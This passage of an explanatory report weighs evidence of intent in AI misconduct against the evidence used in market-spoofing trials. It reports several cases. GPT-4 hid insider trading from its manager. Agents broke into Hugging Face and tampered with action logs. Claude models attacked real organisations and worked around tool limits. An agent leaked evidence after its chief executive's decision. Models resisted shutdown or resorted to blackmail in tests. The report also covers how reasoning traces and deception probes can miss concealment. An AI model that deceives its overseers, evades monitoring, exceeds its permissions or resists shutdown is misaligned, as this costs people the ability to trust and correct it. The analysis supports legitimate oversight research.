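This reply is good because the false belief helps explain why the agent acts as it does, as deception requires. But it explains the agent's behavior through its training, while the law concerns a trader's intent when placing the order. The reply also works only if somebody was misled, and in the market that Tsaknaki and colleagues built, the agent profited from an equation and there was nobody to mislead.

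A simulator can at least measure whether a strategy depends on other traders' reactions. Nandi and colleagues run the same strategy twice against the same underlying price movements, once with prices that respond to displayed orders and once with prices that don't. A sincere seller who displays a large offer should usually do worse when prices respond, because the offer drives the price down, while a spoofer should do better. This comparison is more informative than a low fill ratio, but a lawful strategy could also benefit from the response by luck, and Nandi and colleagues say their measure is not a legal one.

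It also helps to know how developers trained the agent. If they used only fixed historical prices, the agent could not have learned from experience that its own orders move the market. An apparent spoof would then need another explanation, such as a human spoofer in the training data or two honest strategies that happened to overlap.

An agent may be spoofing even if its order pattern looks normal. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to spoof a simulated market while making its orders look like legitimate market making.

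### What simulations cannot show about live markets

*The Agentic Regulator* concludes from such experiments that spoofing by AI agents "arises often". But the experiments cannot show how often it would arise in real markets, because the researchers decide what the agent can do, how the other traders behave and how prices respond. Several researchers chose conditions in which manipulation would be profitable. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, more cautiously describes simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of agents affect a market.

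Byrd's simulated order-book traders lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day to spoofing and kept trading the same way. Real traders would probably change their method, complain to the exchange or leave, which would make the spoofing less profitable. In Byrd's later study, the trader that read social media posts could not learn to distrust them. The simulated agents also faced no risk of prosecution unless the researchers added a penalty.

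The profit from spoofing depends heavily on how strongly prices react to displayed orders, which differs between stocks. Nandi and colleagues estimated this reaction from Nasdaq data for one day in June 2012 by comparing a balanced order book with one where all the orders were on one side. For Microsoft, the expected price change over the next second was about 48% of half the gap between the best bid and the best offer. For Apple, it was about 2%, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. A spoof that worked in a market modelled on Microsoft might therefore earn almost nothing in one modelled on Apple.

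Even those estimates mostly describe how prices moved after ordinary orders, which may reflect real information about supply and demand that fake orders lack. When Nandi and colleagues placed test orders in a separate simulation with traders who reacted for themselves, an order that tilted the book by 0.50 on their scale moved the price no further after one second than one that tilted it by 0.15. The Microsoft estimate had predicted an effect more than three times as large.

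## What AI agents do in experiments and real incidents

The language models in the simulated markets did not discover spoofing, but in an earlier experiment GPT-4 committed another kind of market misconduct and then hid it from its manager. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, described the experiment in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the evidence against it resembles the evidence against the JPMorgan traders more closely than the evidence in most later cases does.

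1. GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio for a fictional firm. It could research the market, trade, and write private notes before acting.
2. The researchers put it under pressure. They sent it messages saying that the firm needed better results, and arranged for its search for good trades to fail.
3. GPT-4 received a tip about a merger that nobody had announced. It knew that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading, which means trading on such information.
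4. It then had to explain its trades to its manager.

GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs. In about nine-tenths of those runs, it gave the manager a different reason for the trade, such as market trends. It usually kept to this story when the manager asked directly.

GPT-4 traded on the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or instructed it not to break the law. When they took away its private notes, it still sometimes made the trade and hid the reason.

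The best evidence of deception is that GPT-4 used the tip in its private reasoning but left it out of its explanation to the manager. Prosecutors used the JPMorgan traders' chats in a similar way.

The rates do not show how often GPT-4 would have done this at a real firm, because all the runs used variations on one scenario that the researchers had built to create pressure. The model may also have treated the set-up as a story about a crooked trader and continued it.

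### Later simulations

More recent models have also misled their simulated bosses, though apparently for different reasons. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported a test in which an agent called Atlas raised a concern with a fictional chief executive, who looked at the evidence and decided to go ahead anyway. Atlas replied, "I respect that the call is yours to make," but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it helped a junior employee leak the evidence.

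Atlas hid its conduct much as GPT-4 had, but it appeared to act because it thought disclosure was ethical. An investigator who knew only that an agent had misled its boss could not tell whether the agent's motive was profit or ethics.

In 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. It presented them as examples that developers can use to measure similar failures, not as an estimate of how common deception is.

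Results for one model may not apply to the next. Anthropic's older models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company says newer models no longer do this, and it traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

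In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

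The investigators had far more evidence than any spoofing prosecutor. Over six days at OpenAI, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with their reasoning traces. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

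METR's conclusion depends partly on what the agents could already do and what they believed. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and return a secret string as proof. The agents soon worked out how to produce these strings without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would reject strings obtained this way. Many had also concluded that their tasks were impossible. Information about the scorer was therefore more useful to them than a stolen answer.

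They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI did not run such a check and they could have passed by submitting the strings. Their mistake does not undermine METR's explanation, since a motive depends on what the actor expects to gain. A spoofer who wrongly thinks that other traders will react to a large order still intends to mislead them.

METR also used AI agents to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each one's apparent reason or reasons for joining.

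| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost every agent was interested in the scorer, but nearly as many were interested in solutions or other agents' records. The conclusion about the agents' main motive therefore depends on the judgement of the AI analysts, which labelled it as the scorer for about 60% of the agents and as solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate and that it did not have time to check the labels carefully.

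Another reason for caution was that the analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR also found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent submitting malicious code under an innocuous label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission.

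METR's wording reflects these limits. METR says the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scorer, and adds that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The conclusion seems reasonable for the group as a whole but is much weaker for any one agent.

The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is clearer. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." METR found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was an intended part of the task. Ethical concerns rarely stopped agents, though a few refused to join or limited what they did. Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans to misconduct, and none that tried.

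Agents also put a lot of work into concealment. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. Their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. The clearest were misleading descriptions of malicious files. METR could not rule out that its search had missed stronger cases.

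### What Anthropic's models believed

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic originally said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, but has since had to revise that conclusion about motive.

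In September, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether the models acted differently.

Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

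A sincere mistake about the simulation therefore does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic described the problem as recklessness combined with "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Mythos 5 did stop when the evidence left no doubt, so it was not completely indifferent to reality.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so a mistake about permission explains more of its behaviour.

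If a trader had done the same, a finding of recklessness would not have proved spoofing, because the CFTC requires intent beyond recklessness. Anthropic's finding still matters for safety, because a company whose systems are under attack gains little from learning that the attacker was reckless and had no settled plan to harm it.

Anthropic's researchers searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, comprising seven separate runs, and no others of similar severity. This is some evidence of how common the behaviour was, but it doesn't show how often agents misbehave when they have the opportunity, because most of the transcripts did not involve a hacking exercise with accidental internet access.

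A better figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The model did this repeatedly, and the total number of runs is known, although they all came from one round of testing.

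### The October report and the false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious conduct. In tests and everyday work, Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data the provider had restricted, and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

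Anthropic attributed most of these cases to "persistence", according to a summary by the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). It meant that when Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. This description is plausible but does not fully explain the motive. Claude may have persisted because it misunderstood the restriction, gave too much weight to finishing, or had learned the habit in training.

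A false statement can prove little about an AI agent's intent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to police. The model wrote that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. It had seen nobody, and the page gave no description.

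The statement was plainly false, but deception also requires that the false belief serve the deceiver's goals, and it is hard to see what Haiku 4.5 stood to gain if the police believed the tip. It may have been filling in the form just as an exercise. Its instructions prohibited making purchases and creating accounts, among other things, but not submitting forms.

Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the cases. This is a reasonable guess, and Anthropic could test it by repeating the tasks with better instructions. Outsiders would find it hard to check because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing security weaknesses.

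### Collecting incidents from social media

The companies investigated their own models or invited outsiders to do so. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, instead collected examples that users had posted on the social network X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developer or user wants. They also counted "scheming-related" conduct, which could be covert or misaligned without being both.

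1. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI together with scheming or a strong reaction and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026.
2. A language model removed posts that seemed irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each remaining post out of 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that was more plausible than an ordinary one.
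4. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

They instructed Opus 4.6 to "default to mundane error" when it was unsure whether conduct was scheming or a mistake. This is rather like the burden of proof in court, where the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, which is closer to the civil standard of proof than the criminal one. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

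Two human experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly more closely than they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each kind of behaviour. In the full set, fewer than 0.5% of posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave one post in 400 a score that high, about half of the 895 posts that scored 5 or more would be mistakes.

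The highest-scoring incident also shows how broad the category is. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming him. This may well have been an attempt to pressure him into accepting the code, but because the agent did it in public, the incident is better evidence of coercion than of deception.

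Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reasonably conclude that a surge in online discussion does not explain all of the growth. The data do not include the number of jobs that went normally, so the growth could still reflect more people giving agents difficult jobs.

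### Chimpanzees and the standard of evidence

Some researchers doubt that the evidence on AI scheming justifies the language used to describe it. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Early reports suggested that chimpanzees were combining signs into something like sentences. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of Nim's signs copied or responded to his teachers' prompts.

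*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the comparison as identifying three shared faults: researchers attribute human traits too readily, rely on anecdotes, and use words for mental states without enough justification.

Gupta and colleagues extend the criticism to research methods. They argue that deceptive-looking behaviour can come from ambiguous instructions, role-play, a learned habit of finishing tasks, or a real internal goal. A study that doesn't separate these explanations cannot support a claim about intent. Their proposed levels of evidence distinguish three kinds of claim:

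- **Behavioural claims** concern what a model does.
- **Functional-impact claims** concern the effects of that behaviour.
- **Causal-mechanistic claims** concern what inside the model produces it.

Stronger claims need different evidence, not more examples of the same behaviour. Scheurer and colleagues, for example, had good evidence that GPT-4 gave its manager a false explanation, but less evidence about what inside the model produced it.

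Gupta and colleagues also show that measurement choices can change the results. When they rescored the same model answers with different AI judges and cut-off points, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also audited a deception test whose creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human raters, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive.

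Some studies find that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave more widely. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on harmless examples of unpopular artistic tastes, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. This result serves as a comparison, as honest traders do in the spoofing cases, so a study of harmful training needs to show a clearly larger effect.

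Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept several of the critics' complaints about laboratory tests, including that some scenarios push models towards bad behaviour. As a partial answer, they offer incidents from ordinary use, which are harder to dismiss as products of an artificial scenario but usually have weaker controls.

The comparison with apes also leaves out an advantage of studying AI. Researchers can come close to replaying the same moment with a model many times and changing one detail, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, whereas nobody could replay a moment with Nim and change one gesture by his teacher. Ape research seems to show that AI researchers should do this routinely. Gupta and colleagues don't reject the findings or the use of human terms altogether.

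### Models that resisted shutdown

A dispute in 2025 showed how much a small change in instructions can alter a model's apparent motive. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models simple tasks and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, even when told to allow it. Many people took this as evidence of self-preservation.

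Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions conflicted, because the models had to complete their tasks and also allow a shutdown that would prevent them from doing so. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. If those models had been trying to preserve themselves, clearer instructions should not have made such a difference.

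Schlatter and colleagues later tested more models and wordings. They reported that several newer models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, and that the rate depended heavily on the wording. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the original result, as Gupta and colleagues say, but probably not every case. Even when ambiguity is the cause, a model that ignores a shutdown instruction to finish its work is still hard to control.

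### How this compares with the spoofing trials

In the spoofing trials, prosecutors could usually show that the trader had repeated the conduct, benefited from it, misled others about it, and behaved differently from honest traders. The evidence about AI agents is patchier.

| Case | Repetition | Benefit to the actor | Concealment | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Tens of thousands of rounds | $1.4 million | Hid his plan to cancel | His own small orders and other traders |
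| GPT-4 as a trader | Many runs of one scenario | Simulated profit for its firm | Gave its manager a false reason | Runs with less pressure or different instructions |
| Hugging Face break-in | About 700 agents, which influenced one another | Expected help with passing the test | Mostly aimed at automated checks | No matched group with solvable tasks |
| Mythos 5's attack in Anthropic's exercise | One original run, plus reruns | Progress on its exercise | None found | Edited reruns and other models |
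| False police tip | One known submission | None apparent | False statement, but no known cover-up | None reported |
| Incidents posted on X | 698 incidents involving different systems | Varies | Not required | None |
| Shutdown tests | Many runs | More tasks completed | Not needed for the result | Runs with clearer instructions |

Most of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack shared a model, and all of them read the same message board, so their actions were not 700 independent pieces of evidence of a motive.

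Benefit is harder to interpret for these agents than it was for Coscia, who kept the money. Some agents at OpenAI risked failing their own tasks to get information that could help others. One wrote that a planned action would be "altruistic" because the agent would never see the result. An investigator who assumed that each agent wanted only its own high score would misread this behaviour. The agents may have been pursuing a shared goal, or following a habit of cooperation learned in training.

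The real incidents most often lack a suitable comparison group. For the Hugging Face attack, that group would be agents with the same access and message board but with tasks they could solve. If those agents also joined the attack, METR's explanation based on impossible tasks and the scorer would look much weaker. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the attackers because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

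## What AI agents write while reasoning, and what probes read inside them

Anthropic had to revise its first account of why Claude attacked real organisations because that account relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Investigators will still want to read such statements, since an agent's written reasoning is often the only part of its record that describes a plan. Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity, which was not possible with Coscia or Smith. They use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property such as deception.

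### How reasoning traces resemble the traders' chats

A model writes its reasoning trace as it works, and not for a court. The JPMorgan traders' chats were useful evidence for the same reason. They helped to show which orders were genuine, and a trace could do the same for a trading agent. It might also record what the agent expected other traders to believe, which order data can't show. Only language models leave this kind of evidence, though, and the agent that learned to spoof in Byrd's simulation wrote nothing.

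There is some reason to expect traces to be frank in reasoning models, which learn to write a long trace before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers reward the final result and don't directly supervise the trace, so training shapes the trace only through its contribution to that result. If the rewards teach a model to keep an intention out of its answers, the intention may still appear in its trace. The argument doesn't extend to ordinary models that write out their reasoning when prompted, because training pushes everything they write, including that reasoning, to look helpful and harmless.

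The value of reasoning traces as evidence of intent also depends on developers not putting training pressure on them. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites numerous incidents in which developers of leading models did so accidentally. If training penalises every trace that mentions a decoy order, the model may stop placing decoys, or it may keep placing them and stop mentioning them.

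### Do traces mention what changed the answer?

Researchers usually test this with hints.

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, uses a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the other answer is right.
3. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
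4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. Across 41,832 runs on 498 questions, hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

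These figures give a rough idea of how much an investigator can infer when a trace doesn't acknowledge a hint. Suppose that a model never acknowledges using a hint it ignored, and that the investigator starts out thinking the hint was as likely as not to have influenced the answer. A missing acknowledgment then lowers the probability of influence from 50% to about 9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which is decent evidence that the hint had no influence. For Seed-1.6-Flash, the probability falls only to about 38%, which is very weak evidence.

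The 9% figure is probably too high for an agent suspected of spoofing. Young also describes a result from Chen and colleagues that is closer to the case of the simulated traders. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned this in their traces less than 2% of the time. A trading agent that learned from its profits to place decoy orders might mention them just as rarely.

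*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as concealment. Someone can honestly explain why they bought copper without mentioning the remark that first made them look at it. But in a spoofing case, the omitted fact would be the purpose of the order, and an account without it would be seriously incomplete.

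Young's results also support the view that traces disclose more than final answers. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers, but the gap could also arise because final answers are shorter and don't need to list everything the model considered.

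### Traces that give a respectable reason

A trace can also mislead by offering a reason that sounds good. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents when their instructions required it. In 65.1% of the traces from one of Anthropic's Claude models, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Someone who read the trace without the original instruction would have thought the model careful and responsible. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, so the same fault produced quite different traces in the two models.

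The researchers prompted the models to write these traces, so the traces may be the less trustworthy kind. An investigator should still compare a trace with the agent's instructions and actions, as jurors had to do with Nowak's remark that the traders intended every order to trade.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike the traders who wrote the chats, an AI model often has reason to think that its situation is an experiment. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) showed several Google models the prompts from a well-known honesty test called MASK and asked whether the models were likely to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models rated most of them implausible, and almost all the models rated prompts from real developers much more believable. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the test prompts, it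 very often named an AI researcher.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may have created some of the suspicion. But if a model does suspect a test, it may write its trace for the evaluators, and that trace could look better or worse than the model's reasoning in real use.

### Will traces stay readable?

The outlook for monitoring models through their reasoning traces worsened somewhat during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over their reasoning traces. A trace is more believable if the model can't easily edit it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models that are better at predicting text can also reason better without writing anything down, and that both reinforcement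 learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through traces to get harder as models become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly found that several of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening.

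### How a probe works

A probe doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, meaning a word or part of a word. A probe looks for a pattern in those numbers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how researchers build one common type:

1. They instruct the model to be either honest or deceptive, and follow this with the beginning of a factual statement. They cut off the last few words, so the ending could still be true or false.
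2. They record the activations at one layer for the last five tokens before the cut.
3. They fit a classifier that separates the honest examples from the deceptive ones. It gives each activation a weight, multiplies each activation by its weight, and adds up the results. In symbols, the score is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, where the h's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant.
4. To check a new message, they calculate the score at each token and take the average.
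5. They set a threshold that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed, and treat any message above it as deceptive.

Using the same statements in both groups keeps the classifier from relying on their subject matter. But it can still learn something other than deception, such as how an instruction to lie changes the activations.

### How often probes are right

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed this method in 2025 and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues at AISI repeated the study, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

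The corrected result is still impressive. It implies that an alarm would multiply the odds of deception by about 73 (the likelihood ratio). But that holds only for cases like those in the test, and later results vary widely.

| Test | Deception caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as published | At least 96% | 1% |
| The same study, after the correction | 73.2% | 1% |
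| *AgentDecept*, agents that falsified something | 56.8% of runs | 2% of neutral turns |
| *AgentDecept*, with a stricter threshold | 18.9% of runs | 1% of neutral turns |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, denials of a hidden goal | 94% | 3% |

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use tools. Its two columns count different things because an agent's run contains many turns. If an honest run has 20 turns and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of honest runs will have at least one false alarm.

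*AgentDecept* has a more basic problem as evidence of intent, because it probed a different model from the one that acted. It replayed Gemini's behaviour through GLM-4.7-Flash and read that model's activations. The probe may be good at recognising a record that looks like falsification, which is useful for an audit, but it can't show what was going on inside Gemini.

Cooney and colleagues set a harder test by training 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One was trained to believe that its user was a woman. It used feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 0.5. The 2025 method had a median score of 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but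 0.52 on the trained models. The researchers' own probe, which measures activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.65. A language model that read the traces scored 0.82, but the researchers had given it an advantage by keeping only cases where the trace revealed the hidden belief.

The best recent results come from Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, who trained more complex probes on about 153,000 examples. In one test, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. The researchers removed the traces so that the conversations looked alike. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. A monitor with access only to the text could not have told them apart, so this is good evidence that the probe detected a difference between the models themselves.

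In the same study, a simpler method separated lies from honest denials about as well as the probe did across eight models with hidden goals. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared how likely it was to answer yes or no. Much of the information therefore seems to have been available without looking at the activations.

### How do researchers know that the examples are deceptive?

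Every figure in the table depends on the examples being labelled correctly. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that labelling them correctly is the main obstacle to progress. To label an answer as deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do, which is what the detector is supposed to discover. Smith and colleagues discuss several cases where the obvious label may be wrong.

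- **The secret agent.** A MASK prompt tells the model that it guards a secret facility under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro says yes, which contradicts the facts in the prompt. But it also writes "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", so it seems to be writing fiction and may not be trying to fool anyone.
- **The insider trader.** In the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 was playing a trading bot called Alpha when it misled its manager, and it may have believed that the real user knew this was a role.
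- **The bioweapon question.** A user asks a biology question, says that the right answer will help build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A wrong answer looks like a deliberate lie. Yet Gemma 3, another Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would hardly have said so.
- **"You are Qwen."** Researchers tell Gemini that it is Qwen, a model made by another company, and it then says that it is Qwen. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may really have changed its belief, which would make the answer honest.

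In a case closer to spoofing, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which conveyed the information without triggering the penalty. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of harsh wording without representing the monitor at all. Its recorded behaviour looks the same either way, as it did for the simulated traders.

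Training a model to lie, as Cooney and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve the labelling problem, because somebody still has to check that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues admit that this is circular. Proving the hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection, so if some lies leave no sign that anyone can find, researchers can't build test cases from them.

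The problem also affects how researchers interpret a probe's failures. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal when it talks to free users. They may be right, but they need separate evidence of that belief. Otherwise, researchers could explain away any lie the probe misses by saying that the model sincerely believed it.

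They did look for such evidence in another case. Their probe did poorly on a model trained to underperform at maths and deny it, so they put an example of the model's hidden behaviour into the conversation. The probe then separated the model's lies from honest denials well. This supports their view that the model had been unaware of the behaviour, although the example might also have made the conversation look more deceptive.

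### Studying what agents do

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the problem by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, without making any claim about intent. Most of their training examples contain the fact that the answer contradicts, so a reader can check the label. However, this approach may flag jokes, and it can miss deception that uses true statements.

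Another option is to use traces as labels, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models when a trace plainly states an intent to deceive. But this labels deception as honest whenever the trace doesn't state the intent, so a detector could score perfectly against these labels while missing the cases where an investigator needs it most.

Their more promising suggestion is to study agents whose actions can contradict their words. If a chatbot says one thing today and the opposite tomorrow, it is hard to tell which statement, if either, reflects a belief. An agent that uses tools also takes actions, which can be compared with what it says. Suppose a purchasing agent tells a supplier that it needs 10,000 units, but the budget it has just filed with its own company allows for 50. The budget is evidence of how many units the agent expected to buy, and researchers can get that evidence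 without questioning the agent.

Smith and colleagues warn that such cases have their own difficulties, because an agent doing real work may act strangely for many reasons. Its apparent deception may be a learned reflex, or it may be a mistake. The purchasing agent, for example, might have misread the budget.

### False statements that deceive nobody

A good deception detector should not flag a model when it says something false without trying to mislead anyone. Gupta and colleagues tested this on two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Meta's Llama 3.3. Every example in the test was honest, so anything the probes flagged was a false positive.

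In one task, the model played an actor rehearsing a scene and recited the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, it was sarcastic or played a game that required wrong answers. The probes' false alarm rates on these tasks were between 87% and 100%. According to Gupta and colleagues, the probes could not distinguish a lie from a scripted line.

The probes did better when the model translated a deceptive statement into Spanish or paraphrased it, with false alarms below 36%. The text was just as deceptive as the actor's line, so the probes were reacting to more than deceptive words. They seem to have been sensitive to whether the model was speaking as the deceptive character or handling somebody else's words. That distinction is closer to intent, but the actor, like the translator, doesn't wish to deceive anyone.

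A probe's output can depend heavily on its training examples. When the model answered as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the answers, while the probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest flagged 4%.

Gupta and colleagues tested only two probes on one fairly old model, and say that the results may not apply to others. An obvious next step would be to run the newer probes on the same tasks. Until a probe has passed such tests, an investigator whose probe flags a trading agent should first check whether the agent was explaining spoofing to a trainee or playing a part in a simulation.

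### What a trace or a probe adds to the log

A trace is most useful when it can be checked against the log. If an agent writes that it will withdraw a large bid as soon as anyone starts to fill it, and then does so repeatedly, investigators can read its purpose in the trace and see in the log that it acted on that purpose. The written plan would be similar to Coscia's cancellation rules, except that the agent could write one plan and follow another. A trace that doesn't mention a decoy proves much less, especially if nobody has measured how often that model leaves out what influenced it.

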